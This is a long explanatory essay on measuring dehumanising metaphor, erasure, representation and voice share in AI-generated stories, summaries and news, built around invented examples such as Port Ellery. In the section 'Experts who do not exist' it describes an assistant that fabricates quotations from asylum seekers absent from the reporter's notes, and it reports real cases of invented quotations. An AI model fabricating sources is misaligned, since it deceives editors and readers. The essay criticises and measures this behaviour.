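The researchers did this for animals, vermin, cargo, disease, machines, and floods or tides. One speaker, who had voted to stop the dumping of foreign goods, promised to vote against "the dumping of undesirable ___ into this country". The sentence scored high for cargo because goods fit the gap well. To check the method, three of the researchers judged whether an animal word could plausibly fill the gaps in a sample of sentences. Their agreement was 0.59, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with the model's log probabilities. By this measure, Republicans have used dehumanising metaphors significantly more than Democrats in the past two decades. The metaphors were also applied slightly but significantly more often to Chinese and Mexican immigrants than to European immigrants in the corresponding periods.

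This method might do better than the word lists on the Port Ellery example. A port can receive 640 containers as easily as 640 asylum seekers, so the first sentence could well score for cargo. But a port can also receive 640 visitors, and a report about cruise passengers might get the same score.

The method also does not measure a speaker's attitude to the treatment described. "The herding of these ___ into stockades" scores highly for animals, but a politician who mentions herding and stockades may be protesting against them.

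### Floods, parasites and retweets

Mendelsohn and Budak (2025), in *When People are Floods*, dealt with posts that might not mention migrants by name at all. They studied 400,000 American tweets about immigration from 2018 and 2019 and looked for seven metaphors: animals, vermin, parasites, water, physical pressure, commodities and war. Each tweet received a score for each metaphor with two parts:

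$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{metaphorical expressions}}{\ln(\text{words}+1)} + \cos(\text{tweet}, \text{example sentences})$$

A language model found the expressions for the first part. A six-word tweet containing "flooding" would get 1/ln 7, or about 0.51, for water. The second part is the similarity between the embedding of the whole tweet and the average embedding of short examples, such as "they flood in". The researchers wrote 104 of these examples because comparing tweets with the word "water" alone favoured literal uses, such as migrants crossing the sea.

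About eight crowd workers judged each of 1,600 tweets. Their agreement was only 0.32, compared with 0.67 for two of the researchers on a smaller set, so Mendelsohn and Budak labelled each tweet with the share of workers who saw a metaphor instead of a yes or no. The version they chose, which used GPT-4o, was in effect tested on pairs of tweets, one in which at least 30 per cent of workers had seen a metaphor and one in which fewer had. It scored the first tweet higher about 73 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When the threshold was 80 per cent of workers, the figure rose to 87. The program was therefore best at detecting metaphors that most people notice. Newer models may do better on less obvious ones.

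Conservative authors scored higher than liberal ones on all seven metaphors, most clearly on war and water. Among liberals, those further to the left used water and commodity metaphors less but animal, vermin and parasite metaphors more. Tweets with these creature metaphors had more retweets, and the link was strongest for liberal authors. Water metaphors were associated with more engagement for conservatives and less for liberals.

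Mendelsohn and Budak read the 25 highest-scoring liberal tweets for each metaphor to see how liberals used it. Some adopted the metaphor, writing of a "wave" of migrants. But others quoted conservative politicians to condemn them, protested that officials "cage them like animals", or turned the insult on their opponents. A retweet of one of these critical posts may express outrage on the migrants' behalf, rather than enjoyment of seeing them compared to vermin. The researchers make no causal claim, and they had no data on who retweeted what. They worry that even critical uses reinforce the metaphor, but acknowledge that nobody knows whether reporting a metaphor does the same harm as using it.

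Their category for animals also includes verbs like "feed" and "shelter", because the people being fed or sheltered have no agency. This reasoning has some merit, but a charity that fed and sheltered 300 people last night has no obvious alternative to those verbs. The commodity metaphor includes migrants "being processed at the border", a phrase many officials would consider ordinary.

Ordinary metaphors may nevertheless be more effective than inflammatory ones. Mendelsohn and Budak cite an experiment in which water metaphors increased support for a border wall, and others in which animal and war metaphors reduced support for anti-immigration views. One explanation is that readers notice an inflammatory comparison and become suspicious of the argument, but hardly notice that "a wave of arrivals" is a comparison.

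### Do numbers numb?

Many people who object to aggregation believe that statistics make readers care less. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (2007) called this psychic numbing. He argued that people who would make great efforts to rescue one victim often become indifferent to victims who are "one of many", and that this helps explain why the world has repeatedly ignored genocide.

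Support for the claim usually comes from experiments in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). In one, 159 people at an American university earned five dollars for a survey and then read a letter from the charity Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger. Some read figures, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. The rest read both.

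| Letter | Average donation |
|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.38 |
| Figures | $1.14 |
| Rokia with figures | $1.43 |

The third result suggests that adding true information about other hungry children makes people less generous to Rokia. In another experiment, the researchers taught some participants about the effect before they read a letter. Those participants gave Rokia less than the others did, and gave no more in response to the figures.

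Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) tested the finding again in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and found no support for it. In two of the original experiments, the type of letter had accounted for about 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in donations. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, in a database of replications, lists the replication's estimate as zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that ended at 0.3 per cent.

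Gilad Feldman, one of the three replicators, described the wider evidence in a signed peer review. A 2016 analysis of 41 results had found a weak effect (a correlation of 0.05). When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the correlation fell to 0.002. Feldman calls the replicators' experiment a conceptual replication, meaning it tested the same idea without copying every detail. A defender of the original could therefore blame the differences for the result, but that defence is much less convincing against the reanalysis.

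Even the original experiments were a poor test of wording. Rokia's letter included a photograph and a promise that the money would go to her, while the other letter listed crises in four countries. In the experiment that also taught people about the effect, participants who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the figures. This result fits poorly with a theory about numbness.

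A newsroom should therefore not remove figures from its refugee stories in the hope of making readers kinder. The better complaint about the Port Ellery summary is that it gives readers a wrong idea of what is happening in the town, which is a problem whatever they feel or give.

### What the editor asked for

Statisticians and security analysts can reasonably reply that counting people and assessing risks is their job. The council can't order beds without knowing how many people need them, and an undercount would hurt the asylum seekers first. A police briefing on smuggling gangs has to be about crime. Some critics of the Copenhagen School want more securitisation, because they think governments will not act on climate change until they treat it as an emergency.

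Evidence of dehumanisation therefore has to be a pattern across a whole text or many texts, not just a number or a mention of the police, and it depends on what the task required. Suppose the original article about Port Ellery had twenty sentences, eight of them about numbers, costs and policing. The other twelve described a pharmacist waiting for permission to work, parents who had asked for a school bus, and a series of threats against the centre that had led to the patrols. The assistant used only the eight. That would be a good answer if the editor had asked for the figures and the official response, but she asked for a summary of the article. By leaving out the threats, the assistant made the people who were being threatened seem dangerous.

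One bad summary could be an accident, so a proper test of an AI summariser would use several hundred articles. Annotators would mark each sentence in the articles and the summaries as being about volume, security or something else, and the researchers would compare the share of each category in the articles with its share in the summaries. Having the source articles makes the judgement easier than it was for Card and colleagues or Mendelsohn and Budak, who studied what people wrote and had no source document to compare it with.

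The test also needs a control, because summaries tend to keep figures and drop anecdotes whatever the subject. The researchers could make a second version of each article in which the newcomers are families who have fled a wildfire, who also need beds, cost the council money and may have police nearby. If the assistant kept the details about the parents and the school bus for the wildfire families but dropped them for the asylum seekers, it would be treating the two groups differently. If it dropped them from both versions, it would be showing a general preference for figures, which the editor could probably correct by asking for a sentence about the people in the centre.

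## How can erasure be measured when there is nothing on the page to flag?

An editor who distrusts the Port Ellery summary can compare it with the original article. The invented article about the new care home never mentions the residents, but the editor has no original to compare it with.

Erasure is the absence of a group, or of facts about its members, where a fair account would include them. Judging what a fair account would include requires some kind of reference. A summary, for example, can't erase someone's nationality if the original never mentioned it. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone alleging erasure must specify who or what is missing, from which text, and what information that text should reflect. The person must also describe a better alternative, show how the text gives the missing people less emphasis than the alternative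 would, and explain why the alternative is better, usually by pointing to a history of leaving the same people out.

Four kinds of reference are common or at least practical.

| Reference | Calculation | What it can show | What people can dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population share | The group's share of characters, divided by its share of the population | Whether a model leaves the group out across many texts | Which population to use |
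| Source document | Share of the source's sentences about the group that survive, compared with the share of other sentences | Whether a summary or translation dropped the group | Whether the source was fair, and what the reader asked for |
| Matched output | Share of texts about group A with some feature, such as a job, minus the share for group B | Whether a model describes otherwise identical people differently | Whether the two groups ought to look alike |
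| List of facts | Listed facts that appear in the text, divided by all listed facts | Whether an account misses something essential | Who wrote the list |

### Twelve per cent of adults, two per cent of characters

Suppose a publisher asks a model for 1,000 short stories about teachers, with one main character each, and 20 of the characters are disabled. In this invented country, disabled people are 12 per cent of adults. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, call the result of the division a representation ratio:

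$$R = \frac{p}{p^*} = \frac{0.02}{0.12} \approx 0.17$$

Disabled characters appear about a sixth as often as their share of the population would suggest. Another 1,000 stories might contain 14 of them or 27, so the figure needs a confidence interval. The Wilson score interval works well for small proportions:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

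With *p* = 0.02, *n* = 1,000 and *z* = 1.96, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.013 to 0.031. Dividing both ends by 0.12 gives a ratio between 0.11 and 0.26, so chance does not explain the shortfall.

The publisher may reply that the stories are about teachers and that only 3 per cent of the country's teachers are disabled. The ratio is then 0.67, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.02, which includes 1, the value for exact proportion. A critic could answer that few disabled people teach because schools have turned them away, and that fiction has no duty to repeat this. Generating more stories would narrow the interval but not settle who is right. Liu and colleagues raise the same problem with a 2023 study of "geographic erasure", which measured how often models completed "I am from" with a country's name and compared this to the country's share of the world's English speakers. They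 ask why a model's output should match that share rather than, say, the home countries of its users.

The count also includes only characters whose disability the story mentions. A good story about a teacher with epilepsy might never mention the epilepsy, so 12 per cent is probably too high a rate to expect. Stories by human authors would be a fairer comparison in this respect, though they leave disabled people out too.

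A single story cannot show erasure. Even if a model generated disabled characters in exact proportion to the population, 88 per cent of its stories about a teacher would have a non-disabled one. The probability of finding no disabled teacher would fall below 5 per cent only after 24 such stories (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.047).

### Maria, the struggling student

Shieh and colleagues collected 500,000 stories from five models from 2023: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Their 100 prompts concerned school, work and relationships in the United States, and none mentioned race, gender or sexuality. Half were neutral about power, such as one asking for a story about a student who excels in science. The other half included a stronger and a weaker party, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one.

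The researchers inferred race from first names, using the records of 27 million Florida voters. Since 88 per cent of voters named John were White, each John in a story counted as 0.88 of a White character, and the rest was divided among other groups. White characters made up 71.0 to 84.1 per cent of characters in the neutral stories, depending on the model and the topic. The researchers then divided each group's share of characters by its share of the US Census population. The median ratio for White characters was 1.25 in school stories and 1.34 in work stories. The medians for other racial groups ranged from 0.22 to 0.66, and the ratio for non-binary characters was 0.10.

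Part of this may be because models tend to choose common names. A model that always chose the most popular first name in the country would leave out every minority even if it had learned no stereotypes about them, and readers would see the same cast as if stereotypes had caused the omission. The results also depend on the prompt. Women were slightly over-represented in these stories (1.07), whereas *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found that models favoured male characters in children's stories when the prompt left gender open.

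The more disturbing result concerns the characters who do appear. These are the counts for four names in the school stories, with 75,000 stories for each type of prompt:

| Name | Student in a neutral story | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |

Maria alone accounts for about 18 per cent of the struggling students. Anyone who counted only how often Latina characters appear would conclude that the mentoring stories had cured the omission. Shieh and colleagues therefore also calculated a subordination ratio:

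$$R_{\text{sub}} = \frac{p(\text{group} \mid \text{weaker role})}{p(\text{group} \mid \text{stronger role})}$$

For single names, the measure is about 37 for Maria and 0.54 for Sarah. In one of Claude's stories, Maria has just moved from Mexico and struggles in Spanish class, although Spanish is her native language, until John patiently tutors her.

Some of the published ratios run into the hundreds or thousands. Like the tokenism figure in the hiring audit, they depend on very small baselines, though the pattern is still clear. For example, Shieh and colleagues report in a later abstract that Claude named a struggling student Juan 1,380 times and a star student Juan once.

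These models are long out of date, but *StereoTales* (2026) still found more than 1,500 over-represented associations in open-ended stories from 23 newer models in ten languages. It also notes that Claude Opus scores 99.7 per cent on BBQ, a standard test of whether a model recognises bias. A model can answer every question on that test correctly and still give the same role to the same people in story after story.

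### No job and no decisions

Stories can leave out a group's ordinary roles even when the prompt guarantees that the group appears. In *Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities* (Coffey, Krahn and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote 25,000 stories about everyday situations such as crossing a street, going to a shop or working at a job. Half were about a person with an intellectual disability and half about a person with no stated diagnosis. GPT-4 Turbo then analysed the stories for signs of bias.

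Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate* reports that the characters with intellectual disabilities were supervised more, had less autonomy and took less part in decisions. Special Olympics' *Is AI Fair?* (2026), a press release from the organisation that led the study, adds that in some cases these stories were over 100 times more likely to have a paternalistic tone. A multiple that large probably reflects a small baseline. GPT-4 Turbo was one of the five models studied and also rated the output, including its own.

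The choice of reference is also debatable. Some people with intellectual disabilities do have help with decisions, so a fair set of stories need not show characters with and without these disabilities as equally independent. Surveys of how many people with intellectual disabilities have jobs, homes and partners would be a better standard. Age needs no such allowance, because an intellectual disability does not make anyone younger, yet the models tended to make the characters with intellectual disabilities younger even when the prompt gave no age.

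*Marked Personas* (2023) found a related pattern in 30 stories for each of 15 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity. Apart from explicit labels, the only words that distinguished stories about groups usually treated as the default were "town" and "shop". Stories about other groups, especially women of colour, had "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard". These words are complimentary, but stories that always show a woman overcoming something leave out her everyday life.

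*Once Upon a Bias* (2026) applies the matched design to bedtime stories. It keeps the model, the narrator and the country the same and changes only the gender of the child who will hear the story. The words "my daughter" don't indicate whether she likes astronomy, so a consistent difference in subject matter must come from the model's assumptions.

### Grateful, proud and never short of money

A portrayal can also include a group and give its members plenty to do, but leave out whatever is hard about their lives. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, looked for this by asking GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral to write social media posts as a disabled person. Some prompts specified autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. The researchers compared the 1,080 generated posts with 1,250 Reddit posts by people who described their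 own disabilities.

A word-rating program classed between 96.4 and 99.7 per cent of each model's posts as positive, but 53.1 per cent of the Reddit posts as negative. A separate classifier found signs of moderate or severe depression in about 47 per cent of the Reddit posts. It found none in GPT-4o-mini's posts, including the 60 that the model wrote as a person with depression. "Community", "journey", "inclusion" and "grateful" were typical of the models' posts, and "job", "pain", "school" and "money" of the Reddit posts.

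Set beside disabled people's own accounts, the models' excess of good cheer becomes evidence of omission.

Reddit is a questionable standard, however, because people often visit a forum when something has gone wrong, and 204 of the posts came from a forum devoted to depression. The models, meanwhile, were told to introduce themselves, and introductions tend to be positive. Disabled people's lives are probably less bleak on average than these posts, but that hardly justifies the lack of any sign of depression in 60 narrators who were supposed to have it.

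A bigger problem is that the models were cheerful about everyone. Bombieri and colleagues also collected 1,080 posts written as simply "a person", and nearly all of those were positive too. What the study lacks is a set of Reddit posts by people in general. If 45 per cent of those turned out to be negative, the models would be hiding almost as much of everyone's trouble as of disabled people's. The useful figure is the difference between the two gaps:

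$$(N_{\text{real}} - N_{\text{model}})_{\text{disabled}} - (N_{\text{real}} - N_{\text{model}})_{\text{general}}$$

Here *N* is the share of negative posts. A value near zero would suggest a general habit of writing cheerful posts, which could still do more harm where the difficulty matters, as in a summary of someone's care needs.

The generic posts also used words such as "career", "profession", "festival" and "dinner" more than the disability posts did, and Bombieri and colleagues conclude that the models link work and leisure with non-disabled people. The evidence on work is weak. "Career" only just reached statistical significance in a comparison of a great many words, and the group of words labelled "Work and Career" also contains "wait", "hit" and "status", which came from one of the prompts. Even so, "job" was the emotion-linked word that most distinguished real disabled people's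 posts from the models' imitations. Many of the real posts were presumably about losing a job or failing to get one, but the people who wrote them were still thinking about work.

Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, reach a similar conclusion about rewriting. Based on the output of ten models, they argue that safety training reduces openly harmful text but leaves a sanitised version of how autistic people communicate.

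### Cities that no model recommends

Cultures can be erased in the same ways. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes omission, where a culture does not appear at all, from simplification, where only one side of it appears.

One study of omission collected 280 answers to prompts such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" Eight of the world's 22 sub-regions never came up, including Western, Eastern and Central Africa. Southern Europe appeared in 48.9 per cent of answers and Northern Europe in 27.9 per cent. The Northern European city was always London.

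The eight zeros do not all mean the same thing. Zero out of 280 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 per cent. Polynesia and Micronesia have far less than a thousandth of the world's population, so if the answers followed population, neither would be likely to appear in so small a sample. Western and Eastern Africa have more than a tenth of the world's people, so chance can't explain their absence. A travel company might prefer to compare the answers with tourist numbers, which would make the model look fairer but would also keep sending tourists to the same places.

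To measure simplification, crowd workers labelled the themes in 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities. Eight of the ten cities with the most mentions of culture were Western, and nine of the ten with the fewest were in Africa or Asia. Seven of the ten that scored highest on economic themes were also in Africa or Asia. A paragraph about Luanda's oil industry is reasonable by itself, and the problem appears only across many descriptions, when culture comes up more often for Western cities and economics more often for African and Asian ones.

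*The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations* (2024) found that ChatGPT's texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans resembled one another more than its texts about White Americans did. This kind of simplification is visible only when texts are compared. Broader measurement is still missing. *Position* (2026) lists as an open problem which cultures are most prone to erasure and whether this can be predicted before a model is released.

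### No text can mention everyone

A 100-word story has room for perhaps two people, so leaving everyone else out is not erasure. Measuring erasure across a whole collection avoids this objection, because no particular story has to include anyone.

Even with a source document, a single omission may be due to chance. Suppose a fuller article about the care home has 30 sentences, nine of them about the residents, and a model condenses it to five. If the model picked sentences at random, it would leave out all nine about 14 per cent of the time. It would do so for three such articles in a row about three times in a thousand.

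One output can be enough to show erasure when the missing fact changes the meaning. Liu and colleagues give the example of a news summary that says a man "died in an officer-involved shooting", where a better version would say that police officers shot and killed him. If the article said who fired, a reader can find the omission by comparing the summary with the article, without collecting more summaries.

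When a text has no source to compare it with, a list of essential facts can distinguish erasure from lack of space. Suppose a model writes a 300-word history of a mill town, and local historians list ten essential facts, three of them about the Pakistani workers who ran the night shift. If the history includes five of the other seven facts but none of those three, lack of space evidently doesn't explain why all three are missing. Historians might disagree about which facts are essential, so the list should be written before anyone reads the output, with help from people who worked the night shift.

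Forcing a model to mention people creates a different problem, tokenism, which the audit of hiring conversations tried to label. The publisher could raise the representation ratio from 0.17 to 1 by telling the model to make 120 of the 1,000 teachers disabled. If all 120 are there only to inspire their pupils, the stories are worse than before despite the perfect ratio.

The publisher would therefore have to compare the 120 with the other 880 by counting how many in each group teach a named subject, have a partner, make a decision that affects the plot, or have a bad day for reasons unrelated to disability. Some of the 120 should also be dull or lazy if some of the other teachers are.

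## Do members of a group speak in generated text, or are they only spoken about?

A text can mention a group throughout and barely quote its members. Suppose a reporter in Port Ellery gives an AI assistant her notes on the reception centre and asks for a news article. The article mentions people 30 times, and 20 of those mentions are of asylum seekers. Yet seven of its eight quotations come from the mayor, a police inspector and a ministry spokesman. The other comes from an asylum seeker: "We are just happy to be safe," said one woman.

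Voice share is the proportion of quoted or reported speech in a text that belongs to members of a group. It means most beside the group's share of mentions:

$$\text{voice share} = \frac{q_G}{q} = \frac{1}{8} = 0.125 \qquad\qquad \text{mention share} = \frac{m_G}{m} = \frac{20}{30} \approx 0.67$$

Here *q* is the number of quotations and *m* the number of mentions, and the subscript *G* marks the group's own. Dividing voice share by mention share gives 0.19, so the asylum seekers have less than a fifth of the quotations that would match their share of mentions. Counting words instead of quotations widens the gap. If the officials' quotations average 30 words, the woman's seven words are about 3 per cent of all the speech.

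A group's share of quotations need not match its share of mentions. A report on a maternity ward, for example, mentions babies often but doesn't quote them. As with omission, the figure needs a reference, and the best one here is the reporter's notes. If she interviewed six asylum seekers and the assistant's article quotes one, the assistant dropped the other five, but if she interviewed only one, the imbalance comes from her reporting.

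### Finding the speaker

The best-known program of this kind is the Gender Gap Tracker, which has counted the men and women quoted on Canadian news sites since October 2018. *The Gender Gap Tracker* (Torabi Asr, Mazraeh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the program analyses the grammar of each sentence to find a speaker, a reporting verb such as "says", and a clause that contains what the person said. This catches indirect speech ("She said that she would appeal") as well as direct quotations. When a quotation stands alone as a sentence, the program assigns it to the most recent speaker. It then groups the expressions that refer to one person, such as "Justin Trudeau", "the Prime Minister" and "he", and looks up the person's gender by name.

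The researchers compared the program's output with human annotations of 98 articles, counting a match whenever the program captured at least 30 per cent of a quotation. The program found about 83 per cent of the quotations and picked the right speaker for 86 per cent of those. It found 76.5 per cent of the men quoted and 64.6 per cent of the women. Women made up 27.5 per cent of the sources listed by the annotators and 24.8 per cent of those listed by the program, so its errors seem to slightly exaggerate the gap between men and women. That estimate is rough, because the published counts imply more than fifty sources per article, which looks too high.

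Across about 613,000 articles from seven outlets between October 2018 and September 2020, 29 per cent of the people quoted were women. The figure was 34 per cent in articles by women and 25 per cent in articles by men. *Radar de Parité* (2023), which describes a French-language version of the Tracker, also found too few women. In *Structural Under-Representation of Women in News*, Habereder, Kneib and colleagues (2026) grouped the Tracker's articles from 2019 to 2024 by topic and by the region they reported on. More than 85 per cent of the resulting time series showed no movement towards parity. Topic mattered more than region, and health and culture had the highest shares of women.

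A count of distinct speakers can hide differences in how often each group is quoted. Torabi Asr and colleagues listed the 100 most quoted men and the 100 most quoted women in each month. Over two years, the lists included 295 male politicians and 270 female ones, but the men supplied 103,378 quotations and the women 29,007.

The way shares are averaged also affects the result. Habereder and colleagues calculate the share for each article and then take the mean. Suppose a refugee provides the only quotation in one article and one of nine in another. The mean of the two shares is 0.56, but refugees have only two of the ten quotations, or 0.2, which is the better measure of how much of the quoted speech belongs to them.

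The method is harder to apply to asylum seekers, because a first name doesn't show whether someone has applied for asylum. The Tracker also counts only named people and leaves out any "she said" that it can't link to a name, so it would miss the woman in Port Ellery and report a voice share of zero. This error would be common, because asylum seekers often have good reasons not to give a newspaper their names.

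Newer programs are better at working out who is speaking. Michel, Attali and Epure (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, report 94.5 per cent accuracy on 22 English novels. Accuracy was 99.3 per cent when the narrator named the speaker, 95.5 per cent for phrases like "she said", and 89.3 per cent when the reader had to infer the speaker from the conversation. These scores cover only characters mentioned at least ten times in the novel, so the test would have left out someone who speaks once and disappears, as the woman in Port Ellery does.

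### Reasons, feelings and the word "claimed"

The officials in the article explain what is happening, while the asylum seeker says how she feels. Of the two dimensions of mind described earlier, the article portrays her as having experience but little agency. Quoting ten more asylum seekers who say they are happy to be safe would raise the voice share without correcting this.

News organisations have long quoted different groups in different roles. The Persistent's *When An Expert Is Needed, Media Still Quotes Mostly Men* reports on a worldwide snapshot of the news on 6 May 2025, in which women were much more likely to appear as eyewitnesses or examples of popular opinion than as experts. *Gender and Prestige Bias in Coronavirus News Reporting* (2023) found that women received 24 per cent of the mentions of experts whose gender the researchers could identify, although the relevant fields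 had at least as many women as men. Sentences quoting men averaged 240 characters and those quoting women 236, a statistically significant but very small difference, so the inequality was almost entirely in whom journalists chose to quote.

An annotator could mark whether each quotation contains a feeling, a reason, a proposal or specialist knowledge. It must be possible to give a quotation more than one label. If the woman had said that she was frightened because men shouted threats at the gate every night, she would have expressed a feeling and also given the article's best evidence about security.

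Recording why the writer included a speaker is also useful, but language models have not done it well. *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (Vincent, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 34 news stories. The models had to find every statement attributed to a source and copy out whatever explained the source's presence, such as expertise or lived experience. The best model found 76.6 per cent of the 557 statements. For the explanations, no model matched the human annotations more than about 35 per cent of the time. One difficulty was that a job title is sometimes the whole explanation. All six models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

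Reporting verbs are easier to count. "Said" is neutral, whereas "claimed" suggests that the writer has doubts. If *D* is the share of quotations with a doubting verb, the useful figure is the difference between the group and everyone else:

$$\Delta = D_{\text{group}} - D_{\text{others}}$$

A count of "claimed" as a speech verb has to exclude "claimed asylum", which refers to an application. "Claimed" may also be the right verb for a disputed statement, so a fair comparison would use only disputed statements on both sides. Torabi Asr and colleagues left the contrast between "stated" and "claimed" for future work.

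### Few tests on what models write

No published study seems to calculate voice share for a marginalised group in articles or reports written by a language model. In the closest work, *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise debates in the European Parliament. They extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker and compared it with what that person had said. The comparison matters because a summary can get high standard scores even if it turns a speaker's opposition into support.

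The models systematically left out people who spoke in the middle of a debate. They represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and left-of-centre parties fared better. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no difference. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the results reduced the bias against the middle of the debate, but the differences between parties and languages persisted. For the reporter in Port Ellery, this suggests that an interview halfway through her notes is at risk of being left out, whoever gave it, and that asking the model for equal attention may not prevent this.

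*Whose Story Gets Told* (2026) examined summaries of interviews in which people described their lives. The summaries reused about the same proportion of everyone's wording, but some models preserved the meaning of White men's accounts better than that of other groups' accounts. One model preserved the meaning of Black men's accounts less well than everyone else's. The measure of meaning relies on embeddings, so it might miss a statement that a summary reversed, and it doesn't track who speaks in the summaries.

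Audits of generated fiction usually don't measure who speaks. *Once Upon a Bias* scored 62,873 bedtime stories for agency and communion (warmth and concern for others), and found more agency and less communion in stories for sons than in stories for daughters. The earlier audits that *Neutrality Bites* (2026) reviews covered themes, physical appearance, power and occupations. Audits could also measure dialogue, since programs for finding speakers in novels already exist.

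### Experts who do not exist

Generated text can contain invented quotations, a problem the Tracker's designers did not have to consider. Suppose the reporter notices the single quotation and asks the assistant to include more asylum seekers' voices. The assistant adds five quotations from "Amira, 29" and "Yusuf, a baker", neither of whom is in her notes. Voice share rises from 1/8 to 6/13, or 0.46, even though the invented quotations make the article much worse.

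Over two months, a site called News-USA Today quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. A program that infers gender from first names would probably count three of the five as women, about twice the share that the Tracker found in real Canadian news. EFF could not establish how the site produced the quotations, but an obvious possibility is that a language model invented them.

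Models can also invent quotations from real people. According to Columbia Journalism Review, a fellow at the publisher Mediahuis used AI without checking its output and attributed invented quotations to eight commentators, academics and journalists. An investigation found fabricated quotations in 15 of the fellow's 53 newsletter posts. Editing doesn't reliably catch them. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes a book that still contained 26 faulty quotations after five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

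Counts of quotations in local newspapers today probably also include some that a model wrote. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a detector on about 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025, and it flagged 9.1 per cent as partly or wholly AI-generated.

For news and reports, the remedy is to count only quotations that someone can trace to a recording, a document or an interview. In the revised article, only the original eight quotations qualify, so the verified voice share is still 0.125. The share of untraceable quotations, 5/13 or 38 per cent, should be reported separately beside it. An editor should treat any untraceable quotation as a reason not to publish.

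### Why a plausible quotation is no substitute

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives reasons to doubt one possible defence of the assistant, that Amira's words are typical of what asylum seekers say and so teach readers something true. The researchers collected answers from 3,200 people in the United States to open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society. Some participants spoke for themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers then told four models, including GPT-4, to answer as members of those groups.

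On the questions about life as a member of a group, the models' answers often resembled outsiders' imitations more than members' own answers. Of the 24 comparisons for each group (six measures for each of four models), the resemblance to outsiders was statistically significant in 18 for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", although people with impaired vision presumably have views on immigration that are unrelated to their eyesight.

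Wang and colleagues attribute this misportrayal to the training text. Writers seldom state their own identity, so a passage that mentions "a blind person" may well have been written by someone who isn't blind. They also found flattening, meaning a model's answers for a group vary less than the members' real answers. Training rewards a model for predicting the most likely wording, which favours common answers over the full range. Using names associated with a group instead of labels, and making the output more random, reduced these problems but did not remove them.

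Misportrayal did not appear when the models judged whether a message was offensive. The models date from 2023, and the researchers limit their claims to models trained mainly to predict online text. A current model might write a quotation that no asylum seeker would find odd.

Invented speech would still not be anyone's testimony. A real resident of the centre can tell the reporter something unexpected, for example that the last bus leaves before the evening English class ends. She can also complain if the newspaper gets it wrong. Wang and colleagues connect invented speech to a long history of people speaking for others, in which relatives and carers promoted medical treatment for autistic people who wanted accommodations and less stigma.

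Simulated speech can be useful if everyone knows what it is. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a tool that listened to a discussion and suggested what absent groups might say. It was tried in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Participants said it raised perspectives they had not considered, but they found some of its contributions too general and worried about relying on it. A newsroom could use such a tool to decide whom to interview, then leave the generated words out of the article.

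### Characters who all talk alike

Quotations in fiction are invented and have no source to trace, so voice share can include them all. But voice share doesn't measure what the characters say. In the mentoring stories described earlier, Maria and John might each have half the dialogue, with Maria saying she doesn't understand and John explaining. Counting who asks and who explains would reveal that difference.

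Flattening is a particular risk in fiction because nobody expects the characters to be real. To measure it, a researcher could collect one speech from each of *n* refugee characters in comparable scenes and calculate the average distance between their embeddings, which is one of the measures that Wang and colleagues used:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{u}_j)\bigr)$$

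Each **u** is the embedding of one speech. If the average is much lower for refugees than for other characters in the same scenes, the refugees are saying much the same thing. A reader would have to find out what they are saying and whether the plot explains the similarity.

News needs a reader for a different reason, which is to catch selective quotation. Programs can count mentions, quotations and reporting verbs, with some errors, and can search the reporter's notes for each quotation. In Port Ellery, a search for "We are just happy to be safe" would find an exact match. Suppose, though, that the woman's sentence in the notes continues, "but my children have had no school since March, and nobody answers our letters." The assistant would then have left out her complaint, even though the speaker and the quotation are real and the voice share is correct.

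## How do AI-drafted welfare, care and immigration documents turn people into cases?

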